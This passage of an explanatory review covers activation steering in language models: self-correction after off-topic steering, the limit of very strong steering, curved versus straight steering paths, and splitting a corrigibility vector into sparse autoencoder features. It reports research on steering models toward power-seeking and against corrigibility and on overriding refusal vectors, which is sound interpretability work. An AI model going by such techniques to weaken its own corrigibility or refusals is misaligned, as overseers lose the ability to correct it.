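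To find out whether the vector itself triggers restarts, the researchers gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about 50% of those restarts improved the answer. Reading off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the vector in its activations. Continued steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

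Another experiment examined why the model stays on topic after recovering, while the vector is still active. It compared steered text from 447 recoveries under three conditions, using a different relevance score.

| Text before the scored passage | Relevance |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text of matched length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own response up to its restart | 54.5 |

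Relevant text in the context thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The researchers suggest that the model's own correction may be a stronger cue than ordinary relevant text, or that self-correction may engage other internal mechanisms. Selection could also contribute, because a response counted as a recovery only if its last attempt scored higher than its first, while the continuations in the second row were not filtered this way.

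Some evidence suggests that features inside the model contribute to recovery. The activity of 26 features differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%, while removing random features of similar activity left it at 4.2%. On 20 new prompts, the reduction was 30% to 45%. However, the features are a mixed group, and most recoveries still happened without them.

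Telling the model to stop and return to the topic if it drifted raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%. First attempts scored about the same as before, so the instruction did not noticeably weaken the vector's initial effect. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the restarts were no more likely to succeed.

These experiments don't show whether later layers oppose the vector more strongly after a restart. To test that, researchers could run the same finished response through the model with and without the vector, then compare how far the activations shift along the vector before and after the restart. The text would be identical in both runs, so a smaller shift after the restart would have to come from changes within the forward pass.

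## What very strong steering does in eleven models

Later layers can offset part of an added vector, but normalization limits how much they can add to the residual stream. The steering strength α has no upper limit, so a large enough α must make the vector outweigh everything else in the stream. Taimeskhanov and colleagues study how the output changes as α increases toward that point. They prove three results in a simplified model with no later layers, derive the large-α limit for a transformer, and compare the predictions with the behavior of eleven language models.

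### A model with nothing after the vector

In the simplified model, each context has its own vector h, which training adjusts directly instead of adjusting a network that computes it. A linear decoder and a softmax turn h into next-token probabilities, so a steering vector added to h has only a direct effect.

Each concept is a set of tokens, and no token belongs to two concepts. In the paper's example, lowercase, capital and Greek letters form three concepts. Every context contains tokens from a single concept, and a token is more likely to follow a context from its own concept than a context from another concept. The model exactly reproduces the probabilities in its training data.

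The steering vector v is the mean difference between contexts with the target concept and an equal number without it. The log-odds of a token z measure how much the concept favors it:

M(z) = average log-probability of z with the concept − average log-probability of z without it

M(z) is positive for every token in the target concept and zero or negative for all others. Because the decoder is linear, adding αv raises each token's logit by αM(z), apart from a constant that the softmax cancels. If p(z) is the token's ordinary probability in some context, its steered probability is

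p_α(z) = p(z) · exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) · exp(αM(z′))

### Why most tokens peak and then fall

Differentiating this formula gives

slope of p_α(z) = p_α(z) · (M(z) − average M)

where the average weights each token by its steered probability. A token therefore gains probability only while its log-odds are above the average. The average itself always rises with α, because its slope is the variance of M. Sooner or later it overtakes every token except those with the highest log-odds, which keep rising. Tokens with the lowest log-odds fall throughout. Tokens outside the target concept have lower log-odds than those inside it, so they peak at a smaller α.

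Suppose the vocabulary is "table", "happy" and "ecstatic". A neutral context gives them probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and a joyful context gives them 10%, 60% and 30%. The words' log-odds are log(10/90) = −2.20, log(60/9) = 1.90 and log(30/1) = 3.40. The table shows the effect of steering the neutral context toward joy.

| α | "table" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
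| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | −1.77 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 40% | 9% | −0.05 |
| 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% | 1.94 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 31% | 69% | 2.93 |
| 3 | 0.0004% | 9% | 91% | 3.27 |

The probability of "happy" peaks just before α = 1, where the average reaches 1.90. "Happy" then loses probability to "ecstatic", although both words belong to the target concept. The peak depends on the context's ordinary probabilities, so the same α can be right for one prompt and too strong for another.

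### The target concept and the other concepts

Let F be the total probability of all the tokens in a concept. Summing the slopes gives

slope of log(F / (1 − F)) = average M inside the concept − average M outside it

For the target concept this gap is always positive, so the concept's probability rises along an S-shaped curve. The curve would be an exact sigmoid if the gap stayed constant. In the example the gap grows from 4.2 to 5.6, so the curve is close to a sigmoid but gets a little steeper. Bigelow and colleagues derive an exactly constant slope by assuming that the model stores concepts as nearly orthogonal directions.

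A sigmoid can look like a straight line over a limited range of α. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly linear responses for vectors representing care, fairness and sanctity in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with straight lines explaining over 97% of the variance. These results agree with the theory but do not test the ends of the curve.

Under the formula, the probability of a concept other than the target approaches zero as steering grows in either direction, provided that none of the concept's tokens has the highest or lowest log-odds. In the paper's verbal summary, the probability returns to its unsteered value, which contradicts both the formula and its proof. Adding a rare token with log-odds of 0 to the example shows why the limit is zero. The rare token's softmax weight stays fixed while the total weight of the other three tokens grows from 1 to about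 297 at α = 3 and 656 at α = −3, so its share shrinks in both directions.

### Does steering always harm performance?

Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. Near α = 0, the simplified model's cross-entropy rises by about

½ · α² · (variance of M, averaged over contexts)

Doubling a small α therefore roughly quadruples the damage. The term proportional to α is zero because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum of its loss. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily degrades overall performance.

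The conclusion rests on testing a perfect model on its own training data. Such a model has the lowest possible cross-entropy, so any change to its probabilities does harm, whether it comes from steering or anything else. For an imperfect model, let m(z) be the amount by which a small unit of steering raises the logit of z. The slope of the cross-entropy at α = 0 is then

average m under the model's probabilities − average m over the actual next tokens

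The change in cross-entropy can be negative. Suppose a word makes up 3% of the test text but the model always gives it a probability of 2%. A vector that raises only this word's logit lowers the cross-entropy until that probability reaches 3%.

In all the models, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text formed a U-shaped curve around α = 0. This is expected, because training had already brought them close to a minimum on similar text. A vector for "evil" also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise found that their measure of task competence generally peaked near zero strength.

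Steering can still greatly improve performance on a particular task, as it did with the reasoning vectors of Sinii and colleagues and Cai and colleagues. These results contradict the broader claim that steering always harms performance, but they are consistent with the U-shape because the vectors may still have raised cross-entropy on web text.

### The limit in a transformer

A real transformer also has later layers and normalization, which change what happens at very large α. The proof uses the first section's expression for the final state, h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is the sum of all later updates.

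1. Because of normalization, the input to every later layer stays below a length that does not depend on α.
2. An attention head averages its values with weights that sum to one, so inputs of limited length give an output of limited length. The same holds for an MLP because it is a continuous function.
3. Only a finite number of layers follow, so R(α) also stays below a fixed length.
4. As α grows, αv outgrows both h and R(α), and the direction of the final state approaches that of v. The final normalization keeps only this direction.

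The logits therefore approach the unembedding of the normalized steering vector, and the prompt no longer has any influence. For large negative α, they approach the unembedding of −v. With LayerNorm, this also requires that the entries of v are not all equal, because subtracting their mean would otherwise leave the zero vector.

This limit is the logit lens applied to the steering vector v, so extreme steering makes a model output whatever tokens the lens gives for v, even if they are unrelated to the concept. For example, the lens gave mostly unrelated strings for one of Gemma's refusal vectors, so a large enough multiple of that vector should produce those strings instead of a refusal.

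| As α grows without limit | Simplified model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | Concentrate on the tokens with the highest log-odds | Approach a fixed distribution |
| Leading tokens | Always belong to the target concept | Depend on the unembedding of v |
| log(F / (1 − F)) for the target concept | Keeps rising | Levels off |
| Cross-entropy | Keeps rising, almost linearly | Levels off |

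Xu and colleagues measured a similar leveling off in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared matched answers with and without a concept by taking the log of the ratio of their probabilities. As steering strength increased, this log ratio first changed linearly, then bent, and finally flattened. They attribute the flattening to activations leaving the region where natural activations lie, but some flattening has to occur anyway because normalization bounds the logits.

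### When only some positions receive the vector

Taimeskhanov and colleagues state the limit for a vector added at every position, but the proof works for each position separately. Only the last position's logits determine the next token, so steering that position alone is enough to make the next token independent of the prompt in the limit. In their experiments, steering only the last position produced the same pattern of peaks and a few dominant tokens.

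The result is different when a researcher steers the prompt but not the generated tokens. At a generated token, no αv is added that could outgrow h, so the output can still depend on the text. The steered positions still affect that token through attention, as *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) notes. This influence also has a limit, because the normalized inputs at the steered positions all approach the same vector and their keys and values stop changing. Those positions then carry almost no information about the prompt in the layers after the steering layer, and a generated token's activation keeps only what it had already received from them in earlier layers.

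Researchers use larger steering factors when they steer fewer tokens. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), the largest factor was 3 when every token received the vector and 5 when every prompt token did. When only the last prompt token received it, the largest factor was 50 in Gemma and 80 in Llama. These maximums were chosen for the experiments and are not measured breaking points, but they suggest that models tolerate much stronger vectors when most of the prompt's activations are intact.

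### Twelve concepts at strength 200

The eleven models range from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion, and include versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. The concepts are evil, joy, depression, optimism, apathy, humor, rudeness, lying, sycophancy, mathematics, coding and medicine.

The researchers took the eight most likely tokens at α = 200 and plotted their probabilities at lower strengths. Most rose, peaked and fell, while a few kept rising. With a vector in a middle layer, the leading tokens usually fit the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy or "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for medicine. For lying, they were a stranger mix that included "thieves", "truth" and "spiritual". Choosing tokens by their probability at α = 200 favors those that strong steering makes likely, so these plots test the prediction less well for the rest of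 the vocabulary.

Vectors added at early layers more often led to unrelated tokens, as the limit predicts, because the logit lens is less accurate for early layers. The dominant tokens generally had the highest log-odds only when the vector was added at the last layer. This is probably because M(z) reflects what the whole model does with a concept, whereas the limit leaves out the layers after the vector.

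To estimate the probability of a whole concept, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength. Gemma 3 12B judged whether each completion expressed the concept. Any related word counted, even in a meaningless sentence, so a high score does not mean the text was usable.

Most of the curves were roughly sigmoid, but those for early layers were erratic, Llama 2 was less consistent than other models, and curves for lying were less clean than those for joy. For some layers and concepts, punctuation became the most likely token over a range of strengths and displaced the concept words. One curve for "evil" in Gemma 3 1B rose, dipped and rose again, mainly because the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. Adding counterexamples to the judge's instructions removed most of the early rise.

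### Moderate strengths and saturated layers

The α at which the limit starts to apply depends on three lengths. The table uses those from an earlier example: 50 for the activation at the steering layer, 10 for the vector, and 500 for the final state. It assumes that the vector is at right angles to everything else and that the rest of the final state keeps its length.

| α | Length added | Turn in the next layer's input | Turn in the final state |
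|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11° | 1° |
| 5 | 50 | 45° | 6° |
| 20 | 200 | 76° | 22° |
| 200 | 2,000 | 89° | 76° |

At α = 20, the steering vector makes up most of the next layer's input but only a minor part of the final state. The output then depends largely on what the later layers add in response to unusual input. The proof only bounds the length of these updates, so it cannot explain why a moderate vector makes a model refuse coherently, or predict the strength at which the text breaks down.

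The same argument suggests that the outputs of the layers just after the steering vector is added can become nearly independent of the prompt well before αv dominates the final state. As the inputs to these layers approach the normalized vector at every position, each MLP neuron settles at a fixed activity. All positions also get nearly the same value vector, so an attention head writes nearly the same output wherever it attends.

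*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) comes closest to measuring MLP saturation. Tuomi studied the mean activation over ordinary text, which is already a component of the residual stream. In Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, this component is about a third or more as long as the whole activation, and it keeps most MLP neurons switched off. Tuomi scaled it at layer 10 and counted the neurons with activity above 0.5.

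| Size of the mean component | Share of neurons above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Removed | 9.7% |
| Normal | 1.05% |
| × 1.5 | 0.35% |
| × 2 | 0.15% |

Strengthening the component soon has little further effect because almost no neurons are left to switch off. In this direction, the MLP response levels off once the added vector is about a third as long as the activation, far below the strengths at which the limit applies.

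A large vector in another direction could have the opposite effect. When Tuomi gave Phi-2 a prompt consisting of one repeated token, LayerNorm's divisor rose 8- to 15-fold. This shrank the mean component in the MLP's input at layer 24 to about a seventh of its normal size, and the share of neurons with positive activity rose from 9% to 79%. Tuomi did not test steering vectors, but a strong one also increases the divisor, so it could make many of the same neurons' activity positive unless it suppresses them itself.

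For attention, Luo and colleagues found that query steering caused harmful shifts more often as its strength increased. At the highest strengths, vectors for wealth-seeking and corrigibility reduced average performance on unrelated tasks to nearly zero. But query steering acts after normalization, so it can shift the attention scores without limit. As its strength grows, a head should attend only to the positions whose keys align best with the vector. A strong vector in the residual stream should instead make the keys at all steered positions alike, so that the scores depend only on distance. Neither study tested these predictions directly by recording attention scores or neuron activity under a very strong residual-stream vector.

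### Repetitive output

In the limit of very strong steering, the model has the same next-token distribution at every step. It repeats one token forever if it always picks the most likely token, and produces unconnected words if it samples.

Strong steering often causes repetition. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) found that strengths above 15 frequently made reasoning models repeat themselves, so it started at 15 and lowered the strength until the repetition stopped. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports that steering a Qwen model between the values of self-direction and security raised a repetition score from 0.09 to as much as 0.74 in one direction but left it near its normal level in the other. This asymmetry is consistent with the limit, because v and −v favor different tokens.

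*Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that steering at the final layer was especially likely to cause repetitive loops in both Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. No later block can adapt the vector to the context, so it pushes the prediction at every token toward the same words.

Perplexity can miss this kind of failure. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), increasing the steering strength tenfold lowered the perplexity of an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B's text from 60.5 to 19.6. The text had become repetitive, with phrases such as "contentment contentment" that the language model scoring it could easily predict. Other models produced incoherent text with high perplexity. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) avoids the problem by having a language model rate coherence from 1 to 5 and keeping only steering settings that average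 above 2.5. In Llama 3.2 3B, coherence was worst at the highest relative strengths.

A model that loops may not have reached the limit, since it can also get stuck copying its own recent text. Such a loop may sustain itself if a single repeated word disrupts the MLPs as Tuomi's prompts did, although repeating a sequence of four tokens did not have that effect. Comparing next-token distributions for unrelated prompts at the same α would help distinguish the causes. Near the limit, the distributions should be almost identical, whereas a model copying its own text should still respond differently to different prompts.

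## Days of the week and the curved shape of activations

Even a moderately strong steering vector can move an activation to a point that no text would produce. For many concepts, natural activations lie near a curved set of much lower dimension than the full space, called the activation manifold. Adding a vector moves the activation in a straight line, which can take it off the manifold. Questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" show this clearly because the seven possible answers form a known cycle.

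### A ring of days

If researchers average a model's activations over all questions with the same answer, the seven averages lie roughly on a ring, in calendar order. Treat the ring as a circle of radius 1, with neighboring days 360°/7, or about 51°, apart. The midpoint of the straight line between two points separated by an angle θ, such as (1, 0) and (cos θ, sin θ), has squared length

((1 + cos θ)² + sin²θ) / 4 = (1 + cos θ) / 2 = cos²(θ/2)

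so it lies at a distance of cos(θ/2) from the center.

| Angle between the two points | Distance of the midpoint from the center |
|---|---|
| 51° (neighboring days) | 0.90 |
| 90° | 0.71 |
| 103° (two days apart) | 0.62 |
| 154° (three days apart) | 0.22 |

Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the activation is close to the center of the ring, where no day lies. Neither normalization nor methods that restore the activation's norm put it back on the ring, because both rescale the whole activation, and the ring is centered on the average weekday activation rather than zero.

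Reusing one vector for several days causes a different problem. The vector from Monday to Tuesday should move any day forward by one, but adding it to Thursday gives a point 1.76 from the center and 18° back toward Wednesday. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states more generally that a fixed vector can follow a concept only if equal steps in the concept change the activation by the same vector throughout the range.

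### Following the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether leaving the curve affects a model's output. They used Llama 3.1 8B and four tasks that involve adding to a weekday, month, letter or age.

To fit the activation manifold, they recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 and kept the 64 directions in which the activations varied most. They averaged the activations for each answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages, closing it into a loop for weekdays and months. They fitted a second curve, the behavior manifold, to the model's output probabilities for the seven days and the combined probability of all other tokens. They first took the square root of each probability, which turns a standard measure of the difference between distributions into ordinary distance.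 The outputs also form a ring, because the model gives most of its probability to the right day and much of the rest to its neighbors.

Distances along the two curves matched closely. For age, the correlation was 0.999, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distances between the activations.

They then moved from one answer's average activation to another's in 50 steps, once along the curve and once along a straight line. At each step they put the intermediate activation into the model and ran the remaining layers. Along the curve, probability moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbors, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day.

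To score how natural an output distribution p is, the researchers find the nearest distribution q on the behavior manifold and compute

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The sum measures overlap and equals 1 when the distributions are identical, which gives a score of 0. If p splits evenly between Monday and Thursday while q gives 80% to Monday and 0% to Thursday, the overlap is √(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.63 and the score is 0.46. Each total in the table is the sum of the scores for all 50 steps, so lower totals are more natural.

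| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score, curved path | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Total score, straight path | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |
| Reverse experiment: fit of the path found | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Reverse experiment: fit of a straight line | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The curved path was about 2.8 times as natural as the straight path on average. For weekdays, though, even the straight path scored only about 0.02 per step, which corresponds to an overlap of 98%. The straight path did much more damage for ages, where its overlap was about 76%.

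In the reverse experiment, the researchers chose 20 output distributions along the behavior manifold and searched for activations that would produce them. The search started on the straight line and had no information about the activation manifold, but the resulting path bent toward that manifold. The last two rows of the table give R², where 1 would mean that a path lies exactly on the fitted curve. The search covered only the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most, which makes a natural path easier to find. For every task except weekdays, the researchers also added a penalty to keep the search from drifting into a high-norm shortcut. The need for this penalty suggests that some unnatural activations can produce natural outputs too.

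### A jump without any misreading

The jump between days would occur even if everything after the intervention were linear, so it does not by itself show that later layers process the midpoint incorrectly. Suppose the average Monday activation gives Monday a logit of 10, its two neighbors 6 and the other days 2, and the average Thursday activation does the same around Thursday. A linear computation would give the midpoint the average of the two sets of logits, with Monday and Thursday at 6 and Tuesday and Wednesday at 4. Among the seven days, Monday and Thursday would each have a probability of 39%, and Tuesday and Wednesday 5% each. An unrelated token with a constant logit of 7 would overtake every day at the midpoint, though it ranks below the top day at either average.

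Both features of the straight path therefore appear in a network that processes every activation in the same simple way. Only about three layers follow layer 28, so a nearly linear response is plausible there, although Wurgaft and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their result shows that intermediate points on the line are unlike natural activations, but it doesn't show that later layers stop working properly on them.

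Some of the difference in results between the curved and straight paths could also come from what each method discarded. On the curved path, the researchers replaced only the 64 selected components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while on the straight path they replaced the whole activation.

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) confined both paths to the same 64 components in the instruction-tuned version of the model. For days of the week, the two paths were then almost equally natural, scoring 0.1014 for the line and 0.1011 for the curve. But neither steered well. A day was the most likely token at no more than 5% of the steps, so the near-tie is weak evidence about curvature.

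The same group also learned a path from differences between the model's outputs. It was about 12 times as natural as the other two on weekdays and 2.4 times as natural on months, but less natural on letters and ages. This method replaced the whole activation, so the confound now favored the new path. Testing straight and curved paths under both replacement rules would separate the effect of the path from that of the replacement. The data are finite and clustered, and Oozeer and colleagues treat the curve as a useful approximation without claiming that a true smooth manifold exists.

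### Curveball steering

Drawing a curve through the weekdays requires knowing their order, and most behaviors have no such order. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) instead describe activations with nonlinear coordinates built from products of their entries. They take a straight step in those coordinates and convert the result back to an ordinary activation. The step is curved in the original space, and its length and direction depend on where it starts.

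They first tested the method on artificial data, with two classes of points on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. The sphere's radius was 10/κ, so a larger κ means stronger curvature. Below κ = 2, straight and curved steering did about equally well at moving points toward the target class. Beyond about κ = 8, straight steering failed badly while Curveball stayed stable. Across all settings, Curveball got at least as close to the target as straight steering in 72.9% of cases.

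This test changes the size of the steering step relative to the sphere as well as the curvature. Between κ = 0.1 and κ = 20, the radius shrinks by a factor of 200, while the range of steering strengths stays the same. Relative to the radius, the same α is therefore 200 times as large on the most curved sphere as on the flattest one, and any straight step that overshoots so far would fail. The test also doesn't use a language model, so it measures where points land but not how later layers process them.

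The results on real models are mixed. The table shows the increase in the probability of choosing the matching answer for the first four concepts, and the increase in a language model's rating out of 100 for the others.

| Concept | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
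| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Corrigibility | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humor | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curvature may not be the reason for the gains, because Curveball also adapts its strength to each activation. On the three multiple-choice concepts where it beat straight steering in Llama (self-awareness, wealth-seeking and power-seeking), it moved activations further when they were further from their targets, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54. For corrigibility, where it lost, the correlation was −0.42, and for the four traits it was close to zero. A control that keeps a straight direction but varies the strength in the same way would show how much the curve adds.

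Raval and colleagues also report the ratio of distance along a learned manifold to straight-line distance as direct evidence of curvature. The ratio is often well above 1, but they measure the first distance in activation units and the second in the compressed code of an autoencoder, so a high ratio doesn't establish that the space is curved. If the code shrank every distance by a factor of three, a perfectly flat space would have a ratio of 3.

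### The validity-decay model

In *Why Steering Works*, Xu and colleagues turn the idea of leaving the manifold into a formula for the whole response to steering. They assume that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it lies from the manifold. The log-odds of the answer that expresses the concept are

(kα + β) · D(α) + b, with D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here k is how far one unit of steering moves the activation toward the concept, β is where the activation starts, and b is a constant. The validity D equals 1 at strength α₀, where the line of steering crosses the manifold, and falls toward 0 on either side at a rate set by L and p. The log-odds of a coherent, relevant answer follow a similar formula without the kα term, so steering affects them only through D.

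The formula fits well, with an average R² of 0.97 to 0.98 for mean differences in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. But Xu and colleagues never measured the distance to the manifold. They chose the shape of D for convenience and fitted its parameters to the same curves it was meant to explain. Positive and negative strengths have their own α₀, L and p, so each concept curve has nine adjustable parameters in total.

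A single normalization step produces the same formula without any manifold. Let v have length 1 and lie at right angles to h, so that the steered activation has length √(‖h‖² + α²). If a later component reads the normalized activation along a fixed direction w, it gets, apart from a constant factor,

(w·h + α w·v) · (1 + α²/‖h‖²)^(−1/2)

This is the validity-decay formula with α₀ = 0, L = ‖h‖² and p = ½. For an activation of length 50, D is 0.98 at α = 10, 0.71 at α = 50 and 0.24 at α = 200. The reader responds to its input the same way at every α, so a good fit is not evidence that later layers have misread anything. Comparing the fitted L and p with ‖h‖² and ½ would be a simple check.

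### Is distance from the manifold the cause?

The model will probably misread some steered activations, because training covers only activations that text produces. If no natural activation switches on a neuron, training can't have made its output useful, but a steering vector may still switch it on. Training doesn't make such outputs harmful either, so failure is possible, but this argument doesn't predict when it will happen.

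An activation's distance from the manifold is almost guaranteed to correlate with the steering vector's other effects, because a stronger vector usually increases both. To test whether the distance causes those effects, an experiment has to change the distance while holding the concept fixed.

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, come closest to this. They trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data, on one billion activations from ordinary text. After adding a steering vector, they mixed the activation with random noise and used the diffusion model to denoise it, which moved it back toward the natural distribution. This correction made the text more fluent at equal concept scores for sparse autoencoder features, sentiment, and personas such as "evil". With the "evil" vector, the model tolerated a strength of 3 with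 the correction as well as a strength of 2 without it. Better-trained diffusion models helped more.

This is fairly good evidence that unnaturalness causes some of the damage. But the correction changes many things at once, including the activation's norm and possibly unrelated content that the vector had disturbed. It also helped most when the vector was at least as long as the average activation, so the evidence is weaker for ordinary steering strengths.

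Distance can't be the only cause, because two additions of nearly equal length can have very different effects depending on their direction. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures how sharply a model's behavior bends in response to small changes in the steering vector. Removing the part of the vector along the sharpest directions barely changed its direction or length (cosine above 0.974), but typically reduced the bending fourfold. Steering along the sharp directions alone reversed the intended behavior in every condition.

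Steering may also fail for reasons unrelated to leaving the manifold. Finlayson and colleagues found that some English activations, mainly those partway through a word, did not produce a non-English token at any steering strength. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists leaving the manifold as one of several possible explanations. Others include vectors that change unrelated features and prompts that need different steering strengths.

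### Why straight additions often work

Over a short distance, a curve is almost straight. A step of length s along the tangent of a circle with radius 1 ends at a distance of √(1 + s²) − 1 from the circle. This distance is 0.005 for s = 0.1, 0.12 for s = 0.5, and 0.41 for s = 1. Halving a short step reduces the distance to about a quarter of what it was.

A full step can also be safe, because adding the difference between the Thursday and Monday averages to the Monday average gives exactly the Thursday average, which lies on the ring. Only partial steps land inside it. An unnatural midpoint may not matter to someone who wants a refusal instead of an answer, since they don't need the model to pass through every stage in between. Finlayson and colleagues propose that steering works by moving activations from one basin to another. If so, an activation doesn't have to land exactly on the manifold,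 because later layers will pull it toward natural values.

Broad behaviors may also vary along nearly straight lines. A mean difference for sentiment or refusal averages over many topics and compares only two groups, whereas the weekdays form seven groups in a circular order. *PersonaManifold* (Xu, Xu and Wu, 2026) tested this for about 2,000 personas in three models by comparing straight paths between pairs of personas with curved paths through regions where other personas lie. It measured coherence as the similarity of a model's responses across a conversation. For the quarter of pairs with the most indirect paths, the curved path scored 0.72 in Llama-3.1-8B and the straight one 0.58. For the quarter with the most direct paths, all methods did about equally well.

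The researchers recommend curved steering when the curved path is more than 1.2 times as long as the straight line, as it is for about 60% of random pairs. That threshold probably overstates how often curvature matters, because they measure path length in a way that also makes rare kinds of variation longer. When they removed this weighting, the curved path's coherence fell to 0.65, so only about half of its advantage came from following the data.

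Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested refusal or sycophancy, which have no known order that a researcher could use to draw the curve. A researcher could still steer toward refusal with vectors that give equal concept scores but move activations to different distances from natural ones. If the vectors that ended farther away reliably produced worse text, even among vectors of equal length, the off-manifold explanation would have much stronger support for the behaviors people usually steer.

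## A corrigibility vector split into sparse features

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to interpret steering vectors, also have trouble with vectors that are far from natural activations. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) studied a mean-difference vector for corrigibility in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. They computed it from 290 pairs of multiple-choice prompts at layer 14, where steering worked best. Both prompts in a pair ask whether the model accepts some change, such as becoming less helpful to users who don't pay, but they end with opposite answers. Since all the questions are about modifying a language model, the researchers warn that the vector may also contain something about computing, which splitting it into recognizable parts could reveal.

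### Encoding and decoding

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this for ordinary activations. Its encoder turns an activation a into a much longer list of feature amounts, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

f(a) = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f(a) + b_dec

The function σ sets negative numbers to zero, and in this SAE it also sets small positive numbers to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. The SAE for layer 14 has 16,384 features, of which about 173 are active on a typical token. The error, e = a − â, is the part of a that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

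Earlier in 2024, Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind had used SAEs to split steering vectors in GPT-2 XL. A single anger feature steered better than the original anger vector, but a wedding vector rebuilt from features steered slightly worse than the original. Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of such failures.

### Why the encoder misreads the vector

The corrigibility vector is much shorter than layer 14 activations on ordinary text, so W_enc v is small and the bias b_enc mostly determines the result. To show this, the researchers also encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no features.

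| Feature | Amount in the corrigibility vector | Amount in the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | Not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

The SAE produces nearly the same decomposition for both. Features 4888 and 15603 also ranked highest in the vectors for six other behaviors, including sycophancy and refusal.

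Making the vector longer doesn't help. On ordinary text, activations have a large negative component along feature 4888 whatever the prompt. The encoder's positive bias cancels this component, so the feature usually stays near zero. Subtracting one activation from another to make the vector removes the component, but the encoder still adds its bias. In the table, the vector adds about 6 to feature 4888 and the bias adds about 89. A vector ten times as long would add about 60, raising the total from about 95 to about 149, further from its usual value near zero.

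The encoder also cannot give features negative values, although a difference between two sets of activations should give many features negative values. Of the features active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts. Among the 100 features with the largest differences, 58 had a negative difference for corrigibility, compared with 44 to 56 for the other behaviors.

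A small example shows the consequences. Let A and B be feature directions of length 1 at right angles, and let

v = 2A − 1.5B

A bias-free encoder that takes the vector's dot products with A and B gets 2 and −1.5. The ReLU keeps the 2 and turns the −1.5 into 0, so the reconstruction is 2A. If a later neuron reads A minus B, the original vector raises its input by 3.5, but the reconstruction raises it by only 2. If the neuron reads B alone, the original lowers its input by 1.5, and the reconstruction leaves it unchanged.

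If the SAE also has a feature C, at right angles to A and with a cosine of −0.82 to B, then C's dot product with v is −1.5 × −0.82 = 1.23, and the encoder outputs 2A + 1.23C. This sum points partly away from B, as it should, but it also includes whatever else C contains. Mayne and colleagues found a real pair of features with this cosine. Feature 14004 is strongly active on the negative corrigibility prompts, while feature 3517 is rarely active on either the positive or the negative prompts. The SAE's output left out 14004 and included 3517.

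C is the right description for some activations. If the prompt's activation is 3B, adding v lowers B to 1.5 and leaves C at zero. If the activation contains no B, adding v activates C. Mayne and colleagues suggest that a steering vector may therefore have no single interpretation that holds for every activation.

### Better ways to split the vector

Mayne and colleagues propose encoding the activations for the positive and negative prompts separately and then subtracting the average feature amounts. Since each activation is its reconstruction plus an error, the decoder bias cancels and
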